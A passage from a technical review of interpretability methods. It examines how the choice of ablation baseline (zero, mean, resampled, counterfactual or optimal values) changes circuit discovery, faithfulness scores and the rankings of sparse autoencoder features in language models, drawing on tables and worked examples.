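| Everything outside the circuit | 3 | −1 |
| The circuit | 4 | 1 |
| Everything | 0 | −7 |

When we replace everything outside the circuit, accuracy is 100% with means and 0% with resampled values. But faithfulness, measured relative to the fully ablated model, is 3/7 with means and (−1 + 7)/(7 + 7) = 3/7 with resampled values. Accuracy doesn't show that the circuit makes the same contribution in both tests, because it depends only on which sport wins. The exact match depends on the contributions being additive, which we can't assume in a language model.

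### Does the ablation determine the task?

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* concludes that a set of prompts doesn't have a single best circuit. Researchers also have to specify how they will ablate everything outside the circuit, so the ablation method partly defines the task.

The clearest evidence comes from tiny transformers whose weights a compiler wrote, so each part's function is known exactly. One of them reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries each letter's position to an attention head. Positions are the same in every string, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another string changes nothing, and the circuit for resample ablation can leave the edge out. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the circuit for zero ablation must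 include the edge.

An earlier study did not account for this. It used the zero-ablation circuits of two such transformers as ground truth but searched for them with three algorithms based on resampling, and none fully recovered them. When the resampling circuits were used as ground truth instead, and two of the algorithms were changed to score edges rather than whole components, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

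On the prompts about John and Mary, zero ablation likewise requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict a name. A mean over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about counterfactuals in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate parts of a model's computation. If the counterfactual substitutes a random name, the circuit has to make the right name more likely than the random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

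The claim fits best when two replacements preserve different information, as zeros and resampled values do for letter positions. It fits the sports circuit less well because means and resampled values from the same prompts preserve the same constant information, so both tests assume the same background mechanisms. With resampling, the circuit also has to outweigh evidence for a wrong sport. This changes how hard the test is, not which background mechanisms the circuit has to include, although we could call it a different task too.

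In the compiled transformers, each ablation had one correct circuit, and a search that used the same ablation could find it, so the claim does not imply that circuits are arbitrary.

### Searching and testing with the same value

Li and Janson varied both steps together. For each of four replacement values, they searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small that did well under that value, and then scored them under the same value. The loss was the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's. On the name task, with circuits of 1,000 edges, optimal ablation (which fits a constant to minimize this loss) left 32% less loss than counterfactual values, 62% less than means and 88% less than resampled values. Setting the optimal loss to 1 makes the gaps easier to compare:

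| Value used to search and to test | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Optimal constant | 1.0 |
| Counterfactual | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.6 |
| Resampled | 8.3 |

The gaps were even larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also had by far the lowest loss on a second task, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

We can't tell from these numbers how much each replacement value changed the circuit and how much it changed the test. Optimal ablation also has a built-in advantage, because it chooses its constants to minimize the same loss used to rank the methods.

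Their comparison with hand-found circuits helps somewhat, since those circuits are the same for every replacement value. On the name task, the best circuit of the same size had 29% lower loss than the hand-found one under optimal ablation. Under the other three values, automatically found circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% lower loss.

The search algorithm also affected the results. When both algorithms used counterfactual values, the newer one found a 385-edge circuit with 48% less loss than the older one's best circuit of similar size.

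### Varying only the search

In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues scored edges by attribution patching with counterfactual, mean or optimal values, then evaluated every circuit the same way, with counterfactual values. They built circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A method's score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. Random circuits score about 0.7.

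| Task | Model | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.25 | – |
| Names | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.04 | – |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.07 | – |
| Multiple choice, colors | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Multiple choice, colors | Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.20 | – |
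| Multiple choice, colors | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.16 | – |
| Science questions, easy | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.22 | – |
| Science questions, easy | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | – |
| Science questions, hard | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.20 | – |

Counterfactual values scored best in every comparison, though sometimes only narrowly. Mueller and colleagues say that the mean and the optimal constant scored about the same. This is true for the name task, but on the multiple-choice task in Qwen the optimal constant roughly halved the distance. The team could fit optimal constants only for the smaller models, and fitted them once for the whole task. Li and Janson fitted them together with each circuit, so the benchmark didn't test the strongest form of optimal ablation.

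Counterfactual values have an advantage here because the test also uses them. Mueller and colleagues say they expected the result for this reason.

They also trained a model to complete the name task with a circuit they had specified in advance. This let them check directly whether edges in the circuit ranked above the others, without replacing anything in the test. The order reversed, with the mean scoring 0.78, the optimal constant 0.77 and counterfactual values 0.73, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is expected from a random one. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they suggest that counterfactual values lead in the table at least partly because of the matching test.

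The table also gives little information about very small circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand. Every size from 0% to 100% of the edges has equal weight, so circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the possible range.

The accuracy of the approximation can affect scores as much as the replacement value does. The scores in the table come from the one-gradient shortcut. On the name task in Qwen, averaging the gradient over five steps between the two prompts' activations lowered the counterfactual score from 0.15 to 0.01, a bigger change than any difference between replacement values in that row. In GPT-2 Small, averaging made no difference, while switching from the counterfactual to the mean raised the score from 0.03 to 0.29. The benchmark didn't test means or optimal constants with averaged gradients, so some of their disadvantage could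 come from approximation error.

### How much circuits change when the value stays the same

Méloux and colleagues also compared counterfactual values with two kinds of mean, including one computed separately for each position, in a one-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama model. We can use the circuits' sizes and overlaps to calculate how many edges each pair shares.

| Task | Values used in the search | Edges in each circuit | Shared edges |
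|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Counterfactual, mean | 16, 28 | 16 |
| Later year | Mean, position mean | 28, 33 | 14 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Counterfactual, mean | 25, 24 | 24 |
| Subject–verb agreement | Counterfactual, position mean | 25, 22 | 21 |
| Names | Counterfactual, position mean | 7, 6 | 2 |
| Names | Mean, position mean | 7, 6 | 2 |

The replacement value had little effect on the agreement task but a large effect on the names task. On the later-year task, patching with the mean found every edge that patching with the counterfactual did, plus 12 more. Results from the two kinds of mean differed more from each other than the ordinary mean's results differed from the counterfactual's.

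But most of these circuits don't work well. The agreement circuits disagreed with the full model on about three quarters of the prompts, and the name circuits on 69% to 82%. We can learn little about circuits that succeed from large differences between circuits of six or seven edges that fail most of the time. The later-year circuits did better, disagreeing on about 20% of prompts, or 41% with the position mean.

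A circuit can also change when the search is repeated on resampled data with the same replacement value. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, two such circuits had an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The counterfactual and mean circuits for the later-year task have an overlap of 16/28, or 0.57, so changing the replacement value for that task changed the circuit about as much as resampling the data did on average.

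Some of the variation between circuits comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of replacing an edge varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was larger relative to the mean and often exceeded it. When scores are this noisy, many edges near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit by chance. A study that attributes a difference between circuits to the replacement value should therefore report how much circuits differ under resampling alone.

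### Where zero and mean ablation agree

The strongest evidence that the choice of replacement value can be unimportant comes from *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. Michael Li and Subramani used paired prompts to find circuits for six tasks in each of five models, keeping the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's examples. They then ablated the same circuits in two ways, setting each component either to zero or to its mean over the task's counterfactual prompts.

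One study compared zero and mean ablation by measuring how much accuracy each task lost when its own circuit or another task's circuit was ablated, which gave 180 comparisons. The losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Stricter rules for which components to keep gave correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to find the circuit, and rose to between 0.91 and 0.98 under stricter rules.

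The average effects of mean and zero ablation were also similar. A high correlation alone wouldn't show this, because the correlation would be 1 even if mean ablation always did half as much damage as zero ablation. The table gives two measures. Necessity is how much more accuracy is lost by ablating the circuit than by ablating the same number and type of random components, as a fraction of the original accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's.

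| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Relevance patching (RelP), another way of scoring components, changes how the gradient passes back through the model. Switching from EAP-IG to RelP reduced the necessity of circuits of heads and MLP blocks from 0.56 to 0.11, whereas switching from zero ablation to mean ablation changed it by only 0.03. Either ablation would have led to the conclusion that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific to their task and that neuron circuits are much more specific.

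Zero and mean ablation didn't agree perfectly. For neuron circuits that RelP found in the two Llama models, necessity was 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation but 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

Some of the agreement may arise because the ablation removed so much of the model. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. On an average addition problem, the top 10% of components in Gemma-2-2B included about 24 of its 26 MLP blocks. A model that loses most of its MLP blocks will probably fail no matter what replaces them. The size of the ablation can't explain the agreement for neurons, because those circuits were a far smaller part of the model.

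The experiment didn't include resampling, which had made the sports circuit collapse. Michael Li and Subramani also studied sparse features in one model, but they ablated them only to zero, so their comparison of zero and mean ablation covers only heads, MLP blocks and neurons.

### Why the studies can all be right

The six studies changed the replacement value at different steps and replaced different parts of the model.

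| Study | Step that varied | What the researchers replaced | Values compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | Finding | Single heads or groups of layers | Noise, swapped words |
| *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* | Evaluating | Everything outside the circuit | Mean, resampled |
| Li and Janson | Both | Everything outside the circuit | Optimal, counterfactual, mean, resampled |
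| Mueller and colleagues | Finding | Single edges, by estimate | Counterfactual, mean, optimal |
| Méloux and colleagues | Finding | Single edges, by estimate | Counterfactual, two means, noise |
| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Evaluating | The circuit itself | Zero, mean |

The two studies that varied only the evaluation seem to disagree the most, since a score fell to zero in one and the correlation was 0.97 in the other. The invented sports model can produce both results. Replacing everything outside the circuit gives a logit difference of 3 with means and −1 with resampled values, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. Replacing the circuit instead gives 4 with means and 1 with resampled values, so the right sport wins either way. The rest of the model usually contains far more components than the circuit, so the values we put there affect the output more.

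Studies also compare different pairs of replacement values. In the sports model, zeroing a part changes the logit difference by exactly as much as setting it to the mean, because neither favors a particular wrong sport, whereas resampling does. A study of this model would therefore find perfect agreement between zero and the mean, but not between the mean and resampling.

Replacement values that give similar results for whole circuits can still rank single components differently. Li and Janson ranked single heads and MLP blocks on the name task by the loss from ablating them, then compared each ranking with the ranking from counterfactual values. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. Replacing a whole circuit can average out such differences, but they directly affect a search for components.

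Finally, some studies restore components and others remove them. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* explains why the choice matters when an output needs two components, as in the earlier product example. Removing either component from the original run reduces the metric to 0, but restoring only one in a corrupted run where both are 0 changes nothing. Zhang and Nanda restored components, while Li and Janson removed them, so their methods could select different components even with the same pair of prompts.

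A more complete experiment would search for circuits with each replacement value and then test every circuit with every value, on the same model and task. None of these studies did this in full, though Li and Janson came close when they used optimal ablation to score some circuits that had been found with counterfactual values. If each circuit did best under the value used to find it, the search would be selecting mechanisms that matter only for that comparison. If the circuits ranked in the same order under every value, the choice of value would mainly affect how harsh the test is.

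## How far conclusions about sparse features depend on the baseline

The most detailed evidence on SAE features comes from Delisle and Tan, though they were studying whether the features that look most important in one SAE also appear in other SAEs trained on the same activations. Ranking features by importance requires an ablation rule, and they repeated the ranking under several rules.

For most models, they trained five SAEs on the middle layer, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. In GPT-2, each SAE had 3,072 features, with 64 active per token. They ranked the features of one SAE by how much ablating each one raised the model's loss on Wikipedia text, then looked for each of the top 50 in the other four SAEs. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one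 of that SAE's directions.

Under zero ablation in GPT-2, the top 50 features recurred in 11 of 200 comparisons (5.5%). Fifty features chosen at random would have recurred in about 47%. The table lists the percentage under each rule.

| Model | All features | Zero | Mean | Integrated gradients from zero | Resampled, any value | Resampled, active values only | Active values, matched position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
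| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 46.0 | 44.5 | 32.0 | 51.5 | 71.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 50.5 | 75.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 51.5 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 39.5 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
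| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 34.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 31.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |

The resampling columns cover every active feature in the first three models but only selected ones in the others. The integrated-gradients results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B did not meet the convergence rule described earlier.

### How different the top 50 must be

These percentages compare SAEs, not ablation rules. We can still use them to work out how different two top-50 lists must be, because whether a feature recurs depends only on its direction, not on the rule that ranked it.

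Give each feature in the first SAE a score from 0 to 1, equal to the share of the other SAEs in which it recurs. In GPT-2, the scores of the top 50 under zero ablation add up to 0.055 × 50 = 2.75. Under resampling from active values, they add up to 41.5. If the two lists have $m$ features in common, those features contribute at most 2.75 to the second total, and the other $50 - m$ contribute at most 1 each. So

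$$41.5 \le 2.75 + (50 - m)$$

and $m$ is at most 11. Switching from zero to active-value resampling therefore replaces at least 39 of the 50 most important features.

Zero and mean ablation both give low recurrence in GPT-2, but this doesn't show that the two rules agree, because the low recurrence could involve the same features or different ones.

### Features that cancel

The low percentages come from the enormous activations on a few tokens. In GPT-2, these activations put 97% of the variance in the middle layer along one direction. An SAE can represent that direction with a single feature, or by combining several features that each point slightly along it and whose other components cancel.

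Suppose the activation has a component of 10 along the dominant direction and nothing along a second direction. Two features with directions (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), both at 25, reproduce it:

$$25\,(0.2,\ 0.98) + 25\,(0.2,\ -0.98) = (10,\ 0)$$

Removing both features moves the activation by 10, but removing only one moves it by 25, because nothing then cancels the other feature's 24.5 units along the second direction. Each feature therefore looks very important when we ablate it alone, even though the two together contribute nothing along the second direction.

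The choice of second direction is arbitrary. Another SAE could use a third direction, with features (0.2, 0, 0.98) and (0.2, 0, −0.98). Their cosine similarity with the first pair is only 0.04, so neither SAE contains the other's features. Delisle and Tan prove that a TopK SAE can reproduce a single direction perfectly in infinitely many such ways. The training objective limits only how many features are active, so it doesn't favor the simplest solution.

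In GPT-2, about 65 features per SAE point slightly or moderately along the dominant direction. They make up 94% of the top 50 features under zero ablation, and only about 3% of them recur.

To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along the dominant direction and a part outside it. Removing the whole contributions one at a time raised GPT-2's loss by a total of 4.83. Removing only the parts outside the dominant direction raised it by 4.71, and removing only the parts along it raised it by 0.06. Across all nine models, the outside parts alone reproduced 71% to 107% of the total. (The two parts need not add up, since the loss isn't linear.)

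Removing many such features together raises the loss by less than the sum of their individual effects. Delisle and Tan jointly removed 455 features that were unusually well aligned with GPT-2's dominant direction, and the loss rose by 2.39, about half the total increase from removing the top 50 separately.

### Why integrated gradients doesn't avoid the problem

Integrated gradients moves all the features together, so the two features in the example cancel each other along the whole path. This does not solve the problem in GPT-2, where recurrence is still only 7%.

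The reason is that each feature's slope includes the model's sensitivity to the second direction. Suppose the metric rises by 1 for each unit along either direction. From a baseline of zero, the credits are

$$25\,(0.2 + 0.98) = 29.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 25\,(0.2 - 0.98) = -19.5$$

The two features' credits correctly sum to 10, but each is much larger in magnitude than the total and depends on which second direction the training run happened to use. Delisle and Tan add up the absolute values of the credits over tokens, so both features rank highly.

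The same example suggests why the other rules give such different results. If the first feature is at 25 on 1.4% of tokens and zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.35, so setting it to its mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. Resampling from all its values usually draws a zero on the tokens where it is active. Occasionally it draws 25 on a token where the feature is normally zero and no partner is active to cancel it.

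Resampling from active values might replace 25 with 24, which changes the activation by only 1 and leaves most of the cancellation intact, so the feature falls in the ranking. This explanation assumes that such features have similar strengths whenever they are active. That is plausible, because earlier work cited by Delisle and Tan found that the enormous values can be mostly independent of the input. But it can't be equally true everywhere, since recurrence in Pythia-1.4B was only 27.5% with active values and 42.5% with matched positions, compared with 62.9% for all features.

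### Changing the SAE instead of the baseline

If the problem comes from how the SAE represents the dominant direction, rankings from an SAE trained without that direction should depend less on the ablation rule. Delisle and Tan repeated the rankings on such SAEs, the remedy described earlier, and in GPT-2 the gap between the rules was much smaller.

| Ablation rule in GPT-2 | Standard SAE | Dominant direction removed |
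|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5.5 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 71.5 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 7.0 | 82.0 |
| Resampled, any value | 4.0 | 77.5 |
| Resampled, active values only | 83.0 | 85.0 |
| Active values, matched position | 87.0 | 89.0 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, all six rules gave recurrence rates between 96% and 99.5% after the same change. The rules may still choose different features, but they no longer differ much in how often those features recur.

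A penalty on the size of the activations also works. Features that point mostly away from the dominant direction need large activations to reproduce it, so the penalty is larger for them. In the example, the two activations add up to 50, while a single aligned feature would need an activation of only 10. Adding the penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAE raised recurrence under zero ablation from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs, which normally train with such a penalty, had 95% to 100% recurrence in all eight models where Delisle and Tan tried them. JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK SAEs.

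For an existing SAE, we can leave the features aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking. This raised recurrence in GPT-2 to 77.5%. In a separate run with ten seeds, leaving the first token out of the loss raised recurrence from 5.5% to 70%, which suggests that much of the damage occurs at that token. Dropping the first token won't always help, because in Qwen-2.5-7B the dominant direction still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without that token.

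These SAEs are small, with only four times as many features as coordinates, and were trained on 5 million tokens. However, doubling the number of SAE features for GPT-2 barely changed the number of partly aligned features.

### The Gemma models

In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the dominant direction accounts for 78% and 70% of the variance, less than in any of the other models. Zero and mean ablation give recurrence between 86.5% and 95%, well above the 58% for all features. Restricting resampling to active values makes little difference in Gemma-2-9B and a moderate difference in Gemma-2-2B.

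Integrated gradients gives 34% and 31%, which is surprising because it uses the same baseline as zero ablation. The replacement value therefore can't explain the gap. By the argument used for GPT-2, the two methods' top-50 lists in Gemma-2-2B share at most 23 features.

The path through states with every feature weakened can explain at most part of the low recurrence, because multiplying each activation by the slope at the observed input, which involves no path, also gives low recurrence, at 45.5% and 16%. Both gradient methods add up absolute credits over tokens, while ablation measures the net change in the loss, so a feature that helps on some tokens and hurts on others would rank much higher with the gradient methods. Delisle and Tan didn't test whether this difference explains the low recurrence. Until someone does, I wouldn't assume that a ranking from zero ablation carries over to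 integrated gradients from zero.

### Recurrence is not correctness

High recurrence doesn't show that a ranking is right, because we could get 100% by selecting features that recur in every SAE, without running the language model at all. A measured effect can also be correct when recurrence is low. For example, ablating one of GPT-2's cancelling features does raise the loss, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the feature represents something important that the model computes.

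The rules with the highest recurrence also measure something narrower, because resampling from active values tests only a feature's strength, not its presence. The rise in recurrence from 5.5% to 83% is therefore not evidence that active-value resampling measures the same thing more accurately.

Delisle and Tan ran one test that doesn't rely on recurrence. They selected five features from a top 50 and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. An edit counted as a success if it switched the model between "is" and "are" and if copying values from a sentence with a different distracting noun did not. The table gives the success rate, averaged over three seeds.

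| Model | Top 50 by zero ablation | Same, without aligned features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 4.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 64.8 |

So in three models, the ranking with low recurrence also contained no useful features for this task. But success rates stayed low in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B after the correction, and in Pythia-160M no ranking produced any successes. The experiment ranked features only by zero ablation, so we don't know whether active-value resampling would have found better features.

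### Tracing a feature back to an attention head

The baseline can also change our conclusions about what drives a feature. In the small forum experiment on Gemma-2-2B from May 2026, the researcher trained a TopK SAE on layer 12 and found a feature that detects the second occurrence of a repeated word, as in "Never stop. Never break." The researcher then ablated that layer's attention heads one at a time and measured how much the feature's activation changed on 2,000 sequences containing a repetition.

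| Head | Set to zero | Set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 appears to drive the feature when its output is ablated to zero. If mean ablation is used instead, ablating head 3 no longer reduces the feature, and ablating any head in the layer changes it by at most about 14%.

The researcher blamed zero ablation for putting the model in a state it never normally reaches. Another explanation is that mean ablation preserves the head's signal, because every test sequence contained a repetition. If the feature is at 10 and a constant signal from the head contributes 5.7 of that, zeroing the head reduces the feature to 4.3, but mean ablation leaves it at 10.

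Replacing head 3's output with its mean over similar sequences without repetitions would help to separate the explanations. If the feature still fell by about half, head 3 probably carries the signal. If the feature hardly changed, the drop from zeroing the head was more likely due to damage.

The two ablations gave similar results for a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing. It fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6. The experiment covered one layer of one model and didn't include resampling. The general pattern held for SAEs trained from three seeds, but the percentages come from one run. Because the experiment replaced the output of heads, it doesn't show how a feature's own baseline affects the credit it receives.

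### How well a gradient predicts single ablations

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the one-gradient shortcut against real ablations of SAE features. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capital cities and subtracting numbers. For each prompt, they set one feature to zero at every token except the first, kept the SAE error, and measured the change in the log probability of the answer.

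| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient predicted the right sign | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correlation with the real effect | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |

The gradient usually showed whether a feature helped or hurt, but in the Gemma models it predicted the size of the effect much less reliably. The sign percentages leave out ablations with no effect and cover only zero ablation. Guo and colleagues also left the first token alone, where much of the damage in GPT-2's standard SAEs seems to arise, so their results might have been worse with it included.

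They also tested how far a feature can move before the gradient becomes unreliable. They moved the last token's activation forward and backward along each feature's direction by the feature's highest observed activation. The real effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the prediction's size for 4% to 24% of features, depending on the model. At five times that distance, this happened for 65% to 74%.

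For a single feature, the usual baselines (zero, the mean or any resampled value) all lie within one maximum activation of the observed value, where the shortcut mostly works. These tests don't cover changing many features at once, which can be a much larger change.

The distance between the baseline and the observed value matters more if we care about which features in the next layer respond. In the TopK SAEs that Li studied, zeroing a feature often changed which downstream features were active, but reducing it by 10% did so in only 19% to 25% of cases. A baseline close to the observed value, such as another active value of similar strength, will therefore change the set of active downstream features less often than zero will.

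### What zero and the mean have in common

Guo and colleagues also split the average effect of an ablation into the two terms used earlier to compare zero with a task mean. For a feature with activation $f$ and slope $s$, the average one-gradient credit from any fixed baseline value $r$ is

$$(\bar f - r)\,\bar s + \text{Cov}(f, s)$$

The covariance is the same for every constant baseline, so a feature's average credits under a zero baseline and a mean baseline of $r$ differ by $r\,\bar s$. A rare feature has a small $r$, so the two baselines give it nearly the same average credit unless its average slope $\bar s$ is large.

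Suppose a feature's activation is 2 on half the prompts, where its slope is 1, and 0 on the other half, where its slope is −3. Its mean activation is 1, its mean slope is −1, and the covariance of activation and slope is 2.

| Baseline value | First term | Covariance | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5, a mean over broader data | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1, the mean over these prompts | 0 | 2 | 2 |

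The feature raises the metric on every prompt where it is active, but we would have concluded that it lowers the metric if we had multiplied the mean activation by the mean slope.

Guo and colleagues measured both terms for features that a statistical method had linked to each task. The covariance was often the larger term and sometimes reversed the sign of the result.

| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
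|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance larger, zero ablation | 52% | 34% | 39% | 17% |
| Covariance larger, mean ablation | 52% | 42% | 39% | 22% |
| Sign reversed, zero ablation | 26% | 17% | 18% | 4% |
| Sign reversed, mean ablation | 20% | 20% | 19% | 13% |

The first term doesn't vanish under mean ablation because the baseline was the feature's mean over the whole task, computed on separate prompts, while the comparison was within groups of prompts with the same answer and length. A feature can be well above its task mean throughout one of these groups. If the baseline had been each group's own mean, the covariance would have been the entire credit.

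Some of the large covariances may be noise, because the groups contained at most eleven prompts. The covariance differed reliably from zero in 24 of 46 estimates for GPT-2, but in only 27 of 227 for Gemma-2-2B.

### Evidence of robustness from image models

The closest agreement between baselines comes from image classifiers. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class such as "zebra". They learned each concept from example images and applied integrated gradients to the activations of an intermediate layer.

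They normally used a baseline of zero, but also tried the mean activation over random images and random noise around that mean. They tested five pairs of concepts and classes in seven layers of each of three networks, with 200 images per pair. For each concept, they ranked the images by the concept's score under each alternative baseline and compared that ranking with the one from a zero baseline. The average rank correlations were 0.98 to 0.99 for the mean and 0.97 to 0.98 for noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in scores was at most 0.03 in each network and tended to grow in later layers.

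This is good evidence that the method ranks images consistently, but we usually want to rank features on the same input. Those rankings can change even when the correlation between images is perfect. Suppose two concepts have these scores on three images:

| Image | Stripes, zero | Stripes, mean | Grass, zero | Grass, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
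| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For each concept, the images rank in the same order with either baseline. But on every image, stripes score higher than grass when the baseline is zero and lower when it is the mean.

The scoring method may also make the baselines look more alike. De Santis and colleagues multiply the credits by a map of where the concept appears in the image, and that map doesn't depend on the baseline. An image with stripes over most of its area will tend to score highly whichever baseline they use. They also discard negative credits and rescale the rest, which removes some of the differences between baselines.

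Integrated gradients on pixels can be much more sensitive to the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested it on 500 images, using a measure of attribution quality where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with a mean image and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method, which replaces the straight path, was much less sensitive, scoring 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314 with the same baselines. So the path can affect how much the baseline matters. These results don't contradict those of De Santis and colleagues, which measure agreement between concept scores rather than the quality of pixel attributions.

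### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have run integrated gradients on the same SAE features and inputs from a zero baseline, a mean baseline and resampled activations. The existing experiments each cover part of the question:

- Delisle and Tan compared all three replacements, but only for ablating one feature at a time. They ran integrated gradients only from zero.
- Guo and colleagues compared zero and the mean with a single gradient.
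- Fillingham and colleagues used integrated gradients between two layers of SAE features, always from zero.
- Marks and colleagues used partner sentences for some datasets and zero for others.
- *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* scored features against a partner prompt and then ablated them to zero.

The baseline can also affect a study's control group. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* drew its random control features from those that had received a score on at least one training example. With a partner prompt as the baseline, a feature that never differed between the two prompts could not be in the circuit or the control. With a baseline of zero, any active feature could receive a score, so a random control chosen the same way would come from a different set of features.

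To compare two baselines directly, we would need to count the top features they share within one SAE, since recurrence across seeds only bounds that number. We would also need to repeat each ranking on a fresh sample of text. If two samples with the same baseline shared only 35 of their top 50 features, an overlap of 33 between the zero and mean baselines would be little evidence that the choice of baseline matters. I would run the comparison on both a standard SAE and one trained without the dominant direction, because the choice of SAE changed recurrence in GPT-2 about as much as the choice of ablation rule did.
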